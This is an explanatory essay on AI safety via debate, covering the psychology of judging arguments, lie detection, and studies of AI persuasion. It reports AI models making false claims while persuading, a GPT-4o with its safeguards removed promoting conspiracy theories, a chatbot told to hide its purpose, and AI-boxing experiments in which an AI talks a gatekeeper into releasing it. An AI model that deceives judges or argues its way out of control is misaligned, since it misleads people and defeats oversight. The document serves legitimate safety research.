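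All the judges chose Blue, including those who only read the transcript. This is an encouraging example of a lay judge deciding a question they could not have answered alone, but it is only one debate. The judge in the room admitted that much of it was "over my head". The later readers could see that judge's questions and doubts, so their verdicts were not independent. Irving and Askell warned against treating the transcript as data. Askell had said in her 2018 talk that people seemed to move towards the right answer, but that "we don't really have enough data to say for sure".

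Together the two debates show a conflict between good judging and clean measurement. Letting the judge ask questions helps the honest debater clear up misunderstandings, but it also brings back signs of lying, because a liar may hesitate or dodge.

### Seven questions and the search for superjudges

These pilots only concerned whether the method could work at all. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to take on seven broader questions:

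1. How good are people at judging debates without any selection or training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones? They might compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people who had more time to think.
3. Does a person who judges well on one subject also judge well on others?
4. Can people learn to judge better, for instance through practice, tournaments or lessons in mapping out an argument?
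5. Which questions do people answer more reliably? Putting a probability as "10 people in 1,000" may avoid errors that a percentage invites.
6. Which limits on the debaters make judging easier? Calm, factual statements might help, though Irving and Askell allowed that emotional ones could turn out to work better.
7. How should several judges work together? They could vote, talk the case over, review one another's reasoning, or follow a structured procedure such as the Delphi technique from forecasting.

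Irving and Askell modelled this programme on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Tetlock called them superforecasters. They did better still in teams, and a short training in probability improved the accuracy of forecasters in general for a year or two. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. Askell was already working on how to identify and train good judges in January 2019, according to *BAGI bios*, a set of short biographies from the Future of Life Institute.

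The plan was to run these experiments before any AI training began. When a questioner asked about the danger of internet trolls, Askell answered that the judgements would come from a vetted pool of people who had done well on questions with known answers. More data would not help if it came from biased or dishonest judges.

Tetlock could keep scoring his superforecasters because every forecast eventually comes true or fails to, but nobody could score superjudges on questions without known answers. Trusting their judgments on those questions would depend on the third question, whether judging ability carries over to new subjects. Irving and Askell knew that expertise often doesn't carry over, but thought the ability to weigh arguments might.

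### Reasons for hope and for worry

Irving and Askell thought the work was easier than ordinary psychology in one respect. Most psychologists study how people behave in everyday life, where they can't control the conditions. An AI developer only needs to find some arrangement in which people judge well, and can train the judges, drop the weak ones and avoid topics that people get wrong. Irving and Askell called this engineering rather than science, but said only careful science could show whether the arrangement had worked.

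They also hoped relative results would be enough. Even if experiments gave researchers 90% confidence that one form of debate leads to the truth, that finding might not hold for advanced AI systems, but a finding that it is reliably better than another form might. A commenter on *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, a LessWrong post about the paper, doubted this because AI systems will have different strengths and weaknesses from people, so the best rules for human debaters may not be the best rules for AI systems. The image debate supports the objection. A time limit handicaps a person who has to invent lies quickly, so tests on people would favour it, but it might hardly affect an AI system.

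A negative result would also be valuable, because it would leave time to try other methods or to slow down dangerous development. The same commenter compared the proposal with Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AI boxing" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played an AI system and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. One success by the AI player is enough to show that the gatekeeper isn't a reliable safeguard. Irving and Askell expected negative results to be easier to believe than positive ones, since the problem gets harder as AI systems improve. This holds if liars gain more from greater ability than honest debaters do. In the debate on P and BPP, the honest side failed because it lacked a simple correction that a more perceptive debater or a better format would have supplied.

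Irving and Askell worried most about false positives. If the human liars are weak, judges will look better than they are. People may lie badly for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as reluctance or lack of practice. The problem is worse with experts, most of whom have spent their careers trying to explain things truthfully, though Irving and Askell made a possible exception for law, politics and philosophy.

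Another risk was that AI developers would replace debate with another method before the experiments proved useful. Irving and Askell still expected some of the knowledge to remain useful, because "the algorithms may change; humans will not".

### How many judgements an experiment needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new form of debate raises judges' accuracy from 60% to 70%. Chance alone will produce differences between two groups of judges, so the groups have to be large enough for a real improvement to stand out. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and want the study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, to be 80%.

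Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of observations n in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p̄ is their average. The values 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With accuracies of 0.6 and 0.7, the square roots are about 0.675 and 0.671, the bracket is about 1.887, and n is about 356 judgements in each condition. If accuracy improves only from 0.6 to 0.65, n rises to about 1,470, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed.

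Judges of the quantum debate had to finish within 15 to 20 minutes. At that pace, 712 judgements take 178 to 237 hours, not counting the time to train debaters and hold the debates.

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, which is rarely true when the same person makes several, because a careless judge will be wrong more often on all of them. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual correction for grouped observations, such as students in the same class. Researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations in a group and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike observations in the same group are. If each judge decides 20 debates and the correlation is a modest 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The experiment then needs about 694 judgements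 per condition, or 35 judges instead of 18.

Transcripts cause the same problem. If 20 people read one debate and react identically, the correlation is 1 and the factor is 20, so their verdicts count as a single observation. Adding readers to the quantum debate would have shown more precisely how people respond to that transcript, but almost nothing about other debates.

A computer scientist can use these formulas as easily as a psychologist can, but the harder decisions come first, such as what counts as an independent observation, what size of difference is worth detecting, and whether a judge who does well has weighed the arguments or noticed the liar's hesitation. Naqvi and colleagues say that treating grouped observations as independent is a particularly common error even among education researchers, who work with people all the time.

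### The call for social scientists

Askell, who trained in philosophy, told her London audience that philosophy was "less useful for running social science experiments than you may think". She asked for people who could scale up the experiments and run them, and singled out experimental psychology, cognitive science and behavioural economics from the many disciplines that the paper would name.

Irving and Askell thought that training an AI system to outperform people at most economically valuable work might require as many as tens of thousands of people, who would answer questions or judge debates in a total of millions, perhaps tens of millions, of brief interactions. These judgements would be used to train the system, in addition to those that researchers collect to study the judges. Social scientists would have to select and train these people, arrange for them to check one another, and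 give more weight to the better ones. Irving and Askell wanted the collaboration to start well before anyone needed it on that scale.

As a first step, several OpenAI researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati led the workshop, and the group continued to meet regularly. OpenAI also planned to fill full-time posts, and its announcement of the paper linked to a job advertisement for them.

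A social scientist commenting on *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* agreed that AI safety needed the profession but found this programme closer to cognitive science than to social science, because it treated human values as something to extract from individual minds. Anthropologists and sociologists, by contrast, study how values differ between cultures and arise from social interaction. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, describes the call as a search for a few experimenters with roughly doctoral-level training who could also work alongside machine-learning researchers.

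## How well people evaluate arguments

By 2019, psychologists had spent decades studying how people judge arguments. Many of their papers showed people accepting arguments because they liked the conclusion, but others showed people recognising when somebody else's argument was better than their own.

### Belief bias

The cleanest tests use syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not the conclusion is actually true. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable.

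In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic four kinds of argument, mostly in short passages written like newspaper articles. In one valid argument with a believable conclusion, no cigarettes are cheap but some addictive things are, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives a valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive.

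An invalid argument can have the same believable conclusion. For example, someone might argue that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Both premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The students had to assume the premises were true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed.

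| Argument | Accepted, experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The two middle rows matter most for debate. When the truth is surprising, the honest debater has a sound argument for something the judge finds hard to believe, while the liar has a flawed argument for something that sounds right. In all three experiments, students accepted the flawed argument more often than the sound one, though the difference was small in the second. In the third, Evans and colleagues told students twice to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, but the students were right only 43% of the time when logic and belief conflicted.

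However, each student read one argument at a time, and nobody pointed out the flaw. In a debate, the opponent could have mentioned the expensive cigarettes in a single sentence. The acceptance rates therefore measure how well people judge arguments without hearing a rebuttal.

In the first experiment, students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often when the conclusion was believable, but told them apart fairly well when it was unbelievable. For years, most psychologists took results like these to show that people reason more carefully about conclusions they disbelieve. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) tested this interpretation on the raw data of 22 studies with 993 participants. It used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say "yes". The first quantity,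 d′, is the distance between the average apparent strengths of valid and invalid arguments, measured in standard deviations.

Across the studies, the distance was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Believable conclusions made people more likely to say "valid" but no worse overall at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. When a person has to pick the valid one of two arguments, the theory predicts that they will be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 67% for believable conclusions and 68% for unbelievable ones. In an experiment by Trippas and colleagues with abstract syllogisms, whose terms people have no beliefs about, participants picked the valid one of two 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

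If belief only changes how readily people accept an argument, it should do little harm in a debate between two equally believable answers, because it favours neither side. When one answer is more believable, its advocate starts with an advantage, which the honest debater has to overcome if that answer is wrong.

### Belief against quality in everyday arguments

Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, studied short political arguments rather than syllogisms, which debaters don't write. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes their three experiments, published in the journal *Cognition*. People in the United States rated how true they found eight claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of one argument about each. The good arguments offered statistics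 or causal evidence, while the bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

Participants rated the good arguments higher, but agreeing with an argument affected their ratings roughly three times as much as its quality did. The result was the same when half of them rated the arguments before stating their beliefs.

In a related experiment, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) had 152 people rate claims on a seven-point scale and arguments on a six-point scale. Each step towards agreement with a claim raised the argument's rating by about 0.325 points, or 1.95 points across the whole belief scale. Good arguments scored only 1.45 points above appeals to authority. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues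 (2025) made the same comparison with 112 people and found a difference of 1.2 points for belief and 0.68 for quality.

These comparisons compare the largest possible difference in belief with a difference in quality that the researchers chose. Two readers one step either side of the midpoint would differ by 0.65 points, less than half the effect of quality in the 2024 experiment. Belief outweighs quality in that experiment only when readers are more than about four and a half steps apart. A judge who knows little about a technical question may have no strong belief to overcome, but a judge of moral or political questions often will. Neither experiment found that good evidence mattered less to people with strong beliefs. It seemed to raise everyone's ratings by about the same amount.

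The 2024 experiment also tested self-contradictory arguments, in which one statement against the conclusion appeared between two in favour of it. Readers rated these only 0.79 points below good arguments and 0.66 points above appeals to authority. In the *Cognition* experiments, the left-wing and right-wing versions of an inconsistent argument used nearly the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. According to Hedrih, participants on each side preferred the version whose conclusion they already agreed with. A dishonest debater could exploit this weakness, but an honest opponent could expose the contradiction by quoting the two conflicting statements.

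Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point out that letting prior belief affect one's opinion of an argument isn't necessarily a mistake. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is true after hearing evidence are the prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the answer is true than if it is false. If the evidence is nine times likelier when the answer is true, a judge who began at 50% should move to 90%, while one who began at 10% should move only to 50%. So even a judge who reasons correctly will reject some true answers that seemed improbable at first, unless the debate is long enough to supply stronger evidence.

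### Evidence on both sides

A debate judge hears both sides, but none of these participants heard both sides of any one question. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 48 Stanford students evidence on both sides of the death penalty debate. Half the students were firmly for the death penalty and half were firmly against it. Each read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each study and replies. The students rated the studies on scales from −8 to 8.

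Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favoured deterrence as better conducted by 3.1 points, while opponents favoured the other study by 1.8 points. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that suits them and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. After seeing the same balanced evidence, both groups reported that their views had become more extreme.

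The first result has held up better than the second. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reran the procedure online with 118 people. Supporters preferred the study that agreed with them by 3.2 points and opponents by 2.8, and both groups again said they had become more extreme. But the 1979 design had no comparison group and relied on people's own accounts of how their views had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different mixtures of evidence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. They found no backlash in any of three survey experiments. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a study of opinions about violent video games, notes that in earlier research, too, people reported polarising, but measurements of their attitudes before and after showed no polarisation and, if anything, a slight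 convergence.

People can therefore think poorly of an unwelcome argument and still move towards its conclusion, so it matters what judges in a debate are asked to report. A biased judge who only has to name a winner may well pick the debater they agreed with from the start. If experimenters also recorded how probable the judge thought each answer was before and after the debate, they could detect an honest debater's influence even when the verdict matched the judge's initial view.

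*Confronting Core Issues* used the language model GPT-3 to write counter-arguments tailored to the opinions each participant cared about most. It found that attitudes polarised only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. A debater who has to change a judge's mind would do better to stay calm, and training would presumably teach it to. The tailoring makes this experiment closer to AI debate than the others, but GPT-3 was adapting to an opinion the participant had stated, while a trained debater would also have learned from the verdicts in many earlier debates.

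### Judging other people's arguments

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a more hopeful account of these failures. In their argumentative theory, people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. A speaker can offer one-sided reasons, since listeners will object to weak ones. Listeners need to be more careful, because a bad argument could mislead them. People would then look irrational when they reason alone and do much better when they evaluate what somebody else says. In a review of the evidence, Mercier argues that more disagreement leads to better outcomes, because people then spend more of the discussion evaluating arguments than producing them.

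The usual example is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. Four cards show A, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other? Many people choose A and 3. The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule, and the 3 card can't break it whatever letter is on its other side.

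David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to students in 1998. Of those who worked alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, about 43% of groups of six (1 − 0.91⁶) would include at least one solver. Even if all of those groups recognised the correct answer, that would not account for the 75% success rate, so some groups must have reached the answer through discussion.

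Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested something closer to the judge's task in 2014. They gave individuals an argument against their answer to a reasoning problem. Many people with a wrong answer switched to the right one, while hardly anyone switched from right to wrong. The most confident people were about as likely to change their minds as the least confident.

This is the best support for debate in older psychology, since it shows people following reasoning they had failed to produce themselves. But the proof is only two or three sentences long and a listener can check all of it, so such puzzles don't meet Irving and Askell's criteria for debate tasks. The group members also had no reason to want a wrong answer, whereas one of the two debaters usually does.

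*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites a study in which Chen and colleagues applied the method, previously used on puzzles, to collecting data for machine learning. People first labelled relations described in a text. Those who disagreed then discussed the case in pairs and could revise their answers, which improved the labels. Here too, the people arguing were also the judges, and they were not assigned sides.

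Discussion doesn't always help, because groups whose members already lean one way can become more extreme. *Knowledge through social networks* reviews this pattern. One explanation is that members hear new arguments mostly for the side the group already favours, so their shift may be reasonable. But that doesn't easily explain why the shift grows when people are made more aware of belonging to a group. A jury in a debate would hear both sides before discussing the case, but its members could still push one another further in the direction they already leaned.

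### An opponent who learns

No participant in these experiments faced an opponent optimised to beat them. Evans and colleagues wrote syllogisms on eight topics to represent a type of argument, whereas an AI debater could try thousands of topics and phrasings during training and keep the ones that won. Experiments with fixed materials can show that a weakness exists, but not how far such a debater could exploit it.

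These experiments also can't show how well someone could correct deception. The readers of bad political arguments had no skilled opponent to explain what was wrong with them, and the students who accepted believable conclusions had nobody to offer a counterexample. Debate strengthens both the deception and the reply to it, and the people in these experiments faced neither. More recently, Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate between AI systems raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though the debaters had not trained against the judges and did not know what the judges believed.

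### Selecting and training judges

Irving and Askell's hope of finding superjudges depends on lasting differences between people, and studies of syllogisms have found some. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 182 participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. One asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The answer is 100 days, because each worker takes 100 days to make one widget, but the tempting answer is 5 days.

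The 111 people who solved at least one of the problems were much better at telling valid syllogisms from invalid ones than the 71 who solved none. Converted as before, the solvers' scores correspond to picking the valid one of two arguments 84% of the time when the conclusions are unbelievable and 74% when they are believable. The figures for those who solved none are 64% and 65%.

A test that takes a few minutes can therefore identify people who evaluate this kind of argument better. But the better reasoners were noticeably worse at evaluating arguments with believable conclusions than those with unbelievable ones, while the weaker reasoners did about equally badly with both. Using the test to select judges would raise average accuracy, but the selected judges would still make more errors when a conclusion is believable, so a liar would do best to defend something plausible.

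Choosing individual judges also takes more than a few test questions. In the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, every student saw two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who correctly accepted one of them, 9 also accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected that argument, 8 accepted the other, so a correct answer on one was almost no help in predicting the answer on the other.

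Most of the evidence on training comes from tasks other than judging debates. Probability lessons from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project made people better forecasters, and his superforecasters seemed less prone to cognitive biases than other people, but nobody was trying to mislead them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also suggests training people against specific biases and teaching them argument mapping, which means diagramming how premises and objections bear on a conclusion, but it does not settle which of these would help someone judge a debate. Expertise in the subject reduces bias in some settings, but expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

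Legal judges, who might be recruited because they listen to opposing advocates for a living, can still trust a tempting first answer. In 2007, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported that trial judges in Florida solved, on average, fewer than half of the problems on the Cognitive Reflection Test. However, the test doesn't involve weighing one side's case against the other's.

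Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, mostly review work on a different skill, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Comparisons between judges and statistical tools give mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe human predictions as vulnerable to fatigue and to cues such as demeanour, which can be striking without being informative. A debate judge who reads a transcript would not see anyone's demeanour. They chose to review these predictions partly because later events show whether a prediction was right, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure. Superjudges would also be hard to identify among experienced judges, because a long record of verdicts doesn't show which were correct.

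## How well people detect deception and resist persuasion

A judge who reasons well can still reach the wrong verdict by believing a false statement, since a liar can argue logically from invented facts. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether people can tell when a stranger is lying, and on average people do only slightly better than chance.

### Lie detection

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 reports, covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 40 judges watched or listened to 16 strangers, each speaking for a little under a minute, and decided which of them were lying. Usually half of the statements were lies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges averaged 54%. They correctly classed 61.3% of the truths but only 47.6% of the lies, so they believed slightly more than half of the lies.

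In 19 studies, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, were no better at detecting lies than people without such experience who heard the same statements. The professionals did worse by 0.025 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across the whole literature, they were slightly more inclined to suspect lies, but they also suspected honest people more. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a similar pattern in trusting people, who believe more of what they hear, true or false, but are no better or worse at telling the two apart. Individuals differ very little in how accurately they detect lies, so a search for exceptional judges is unlikely to find many people with a natural talent for it.

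Psychologists call the tendency to believe others "truth bias". Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, explains it with truth-default theory. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, he writes that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Most communication is honest, so the presumption is usually right, but it leaves people open to the occasional lie. It also makes accuracy depend on how common lies are. With Bond and DePaulo's percentages, judges would be right 60% of the time if nine statements in ten were true, and 49% of the time if nine in ten were lies.

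Levine thinks people beat chance only because a few people are very bad liars, while most lie well enough that their manner reveals nothing. Bond and DePaulo's figures would fit this account if about one lie in seven were obvious to everybody and judges treated the other six exactly like true statements. Training would tend to remove obvious tells from an AI debater, because a debater that had them would keep losing. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, which would be a poor guide to whether a fluent language model is lying.

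### Choosing between two speakers

In a debate between a true answer and a false one, the judge knows that one speaker is wrong. A general tendency to believe no longer helps the liar, because a judge inclined to trust both speakers still has to pick one. Signal detection theory, which Trippas and colleagues applied to syllogisms, gives a rough idea of how much having to choose between the two helps the judge.

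Suppose every statement gives the judge some impression of honesty, and these impressions follow bell curves of equal width for truths and for lies. The judge believes any statement whose impression exceeds a threshold. About 61% of truths and 53% of lies exceed it, so the centre of the truth curve is 0.28 standard deviations above the threshold and the centre of the lie curve is 0.08 above it. The distance between them, d′, is about 0.20. A judge who hears one truth and one lie, and picks the speaker who seems more honest, will be right with probability Φ(0.20/√2), or about 56%.

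Bond and DePaulo did not make this calculation, which is only an illustration. They did average d′ across groups of judges and got 0.24, which would give 57%. Either way, choosing between two speakers adds only two or three points to the 54% that people achieve with one speaker at a time. Truth bias had almost no effect on those judges' overall accuracy, because it raised their accuracy on truths by about as much as it lowered their accuracy on lies. They struggled mainly because honest and dishonest people seem so alike. To choose correctly 75% of the time, a judge would need a d′ of about 0.95, at least four times what people have.

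The calculation also assumes that both speakers seem equally trustworthy. Levine reports that people differ greatly in how honest they seem, and that these differences have little to do with how honest they are. If the liar seems more honest, truth bias favours the liar. This is a bigger problem in experiments with human debaters than with AI debaters that train against copies of themselves.

Debate also gives judges a way to check claims, which most lie-detection experiments leave out. The judges in those experiments had to decide on the spot from a stranger's words and manner. In everyday life, according to Levine, and Bond and DePaulo, people mostly discover lies afterwards, through a confession, physical evidence or somebody else. Debate brings the evidence and the other person into the conversation. In OpenAI's image game, for example, the honest player could reveal the pixel that contradicted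 a false claim, so the judge didn't need to rely on the liar's manner.

Research on questioning suggests why the opponent should do the checking. Seeing someone answer questions makes observers more likely to believe that person, but no better at telling whether the person is lying. Levine found that accuracy does improve when the questions draw out information that distinguishes truth from lies. A judge questioning a single consultant may not know which questions those are, but an opponent who knows the subject has a good chance of finding them and a reason to try. The exchange can also take place in writing, since people who read a transcript did about as well in Bond and DePaulo's comparisons as people who heard or watched the speaker.

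### Persuasion by a single AI system

The liars in these experiments were ordinary people making short statements. A language model can argue for as long as the listener likes and can produce claims, true or invented, far faster than a person can.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much conversations with language models change people's political opinions. The experiments, which the UK's AI Security Institute ran with several universities, involved 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, typically discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's assigned side than a control group did.

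The models used eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

Across all the conversations, an automated fact-check rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate, but the share fell when GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were instructed to use facts. With this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. But among models with the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

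One part of Hackenburg and colleagues' work resembles debate training because it selected replies for their effect on a human audience. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy was small, but training a model directly on people's verdicts would be much stronger optimization than picking the best of 12 replies. Unlike debate, the setup also had no opponent to challenge false claims.

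The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This is only partly reassuring for a judge, because the extra false claims didn't make the model less persuasive either.

A later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with skilled people. The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points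 more. The returning debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They then moved people by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI systems. None of the 275 people the researchers tested in these two studies matched the AI average.

This matters for the 2019 plan to have people stand in for AI debaters. The researchers ran the kind of selection Irving and Askell had suggested, a four-round tournament in which the most persuasive of 1,154 members of the public advanced. Some 87 of the best then moved people by 7.2 points, 5.6 points less than the AI systems did. A judge who resists the best human liars may therefore still be persuaded by an AI system.

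The AI lost its advantage when it had to write at a human pace. Without limits, it replied almost instantly in messages of about 294 words and made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, it made around 12 claims and tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

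Participants hardly noticed the inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a debate judge gives a verdict immediately.

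Knowing what a persuader is trying to do can help people resist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its purpose, the effect fell to 6.3 points. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the purpose from the effect of learning that the chatbot was supposed to hide it.

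### True and false corrections

Language models' ability to persuade can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had a language model argue against it. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, which is unusually large for a single conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about events still in progress.

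Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 2,193 people, changing one feature at a time to find out why the AI was persuasive. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies or replaced the conversation with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments. Unlike participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, these participants showed no sign of resisting once they knew the AI was trying to persuade them. But the warning was general, and the AI was arguing about matters of fact rather than policy.

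These experiments show that people respond to good evidence. To find out whether they respond to bad evidence just as much, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned a model to argue for it or against it. Of the theories participants named, 91% were false. The first three experiments differed in the model and its instructions:

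| Model | Change in belief after arguing against the theory | After arguing for it | Clearly false claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed (1,092 people) | −12.1 points | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o (814 people) | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments (818 people) | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, truth had no reliable advantage in how much people changed their minds on average, although very large changes were more common among those who heard the case against the theory. In the first, participants also thought that the misleading model made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. Truth had a clear advantage only in the third, where the model largely obeyed the instruction to be accurate. Developers can't rely on such an instruction when they use debate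 to supervise a system, because they are trying to find out whether the system is being honest.

### A judge facing two persuaders

A single persuader, then, moves people towards whichever side it argues for, by similar amounts either way. If two equally skilled AI systems argued opposite sides and their effects simply added together, a judge would end up roughly where they started. Debate can only improve on this if the exchange favours the honest side, for instance because a false claim becomes less persuasive once the opponent exposes it.

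The conspiracy experiments provide some evidence that this happens. After hearing an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Hearing only the case for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and hearing only the case against it lowered belief by 12.1, so hearing one side at random would change belief by less than one point on average. Hearing the misleading case and then the correction was better than that, though not as good as hearing only the honest side.

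A real debate would be harder for the honest side. The researchers told participants which AI system had deceived them, and that system had no chance to answer. In a debate, the liar can reply and accuse the honest debater of lying. People rarely notice false claims on their own, so they may be equally poor at noticing false accusations unless there is something they can check.

Rules can remove some of the liar's other advantages. If both debaters have the same word limit, neither can win by making three times as many claims. The honest debater may still run out of space, because a false statistic takes one sentence to state and often several to refute. Judges also know that both debaters want to win. Going by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, this might make judges more cautious about the honest debater as well as the liar.

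The rebuttal always came second in the conspiracy experiments, so they can't show how much of its effect came from its being true. A fairer test would also have an honest AI system speak first and a dishonest one claim to correct it. If the false correction worked equally well, it would mean the judges were believing whoever spoke last.

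## The first human debates at OpenAI and Ought

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI called Reflection-Humans began holding the kind of debates that Irving and Askell had proposed. Its main researchers were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. A physicist paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson has little reason to get them right, and the team expected the same problem with an AI system trained on laypeople's ratings. They looked for debate rules under which the expert would do best by telling the truth.

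### Physics puzzles and lay judges

*Writeup*, an online post from early 2020 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the set-up they arrived at. Two people who understood a physics question debated it before a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and never lied, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The debaters were team members and paid contractors.

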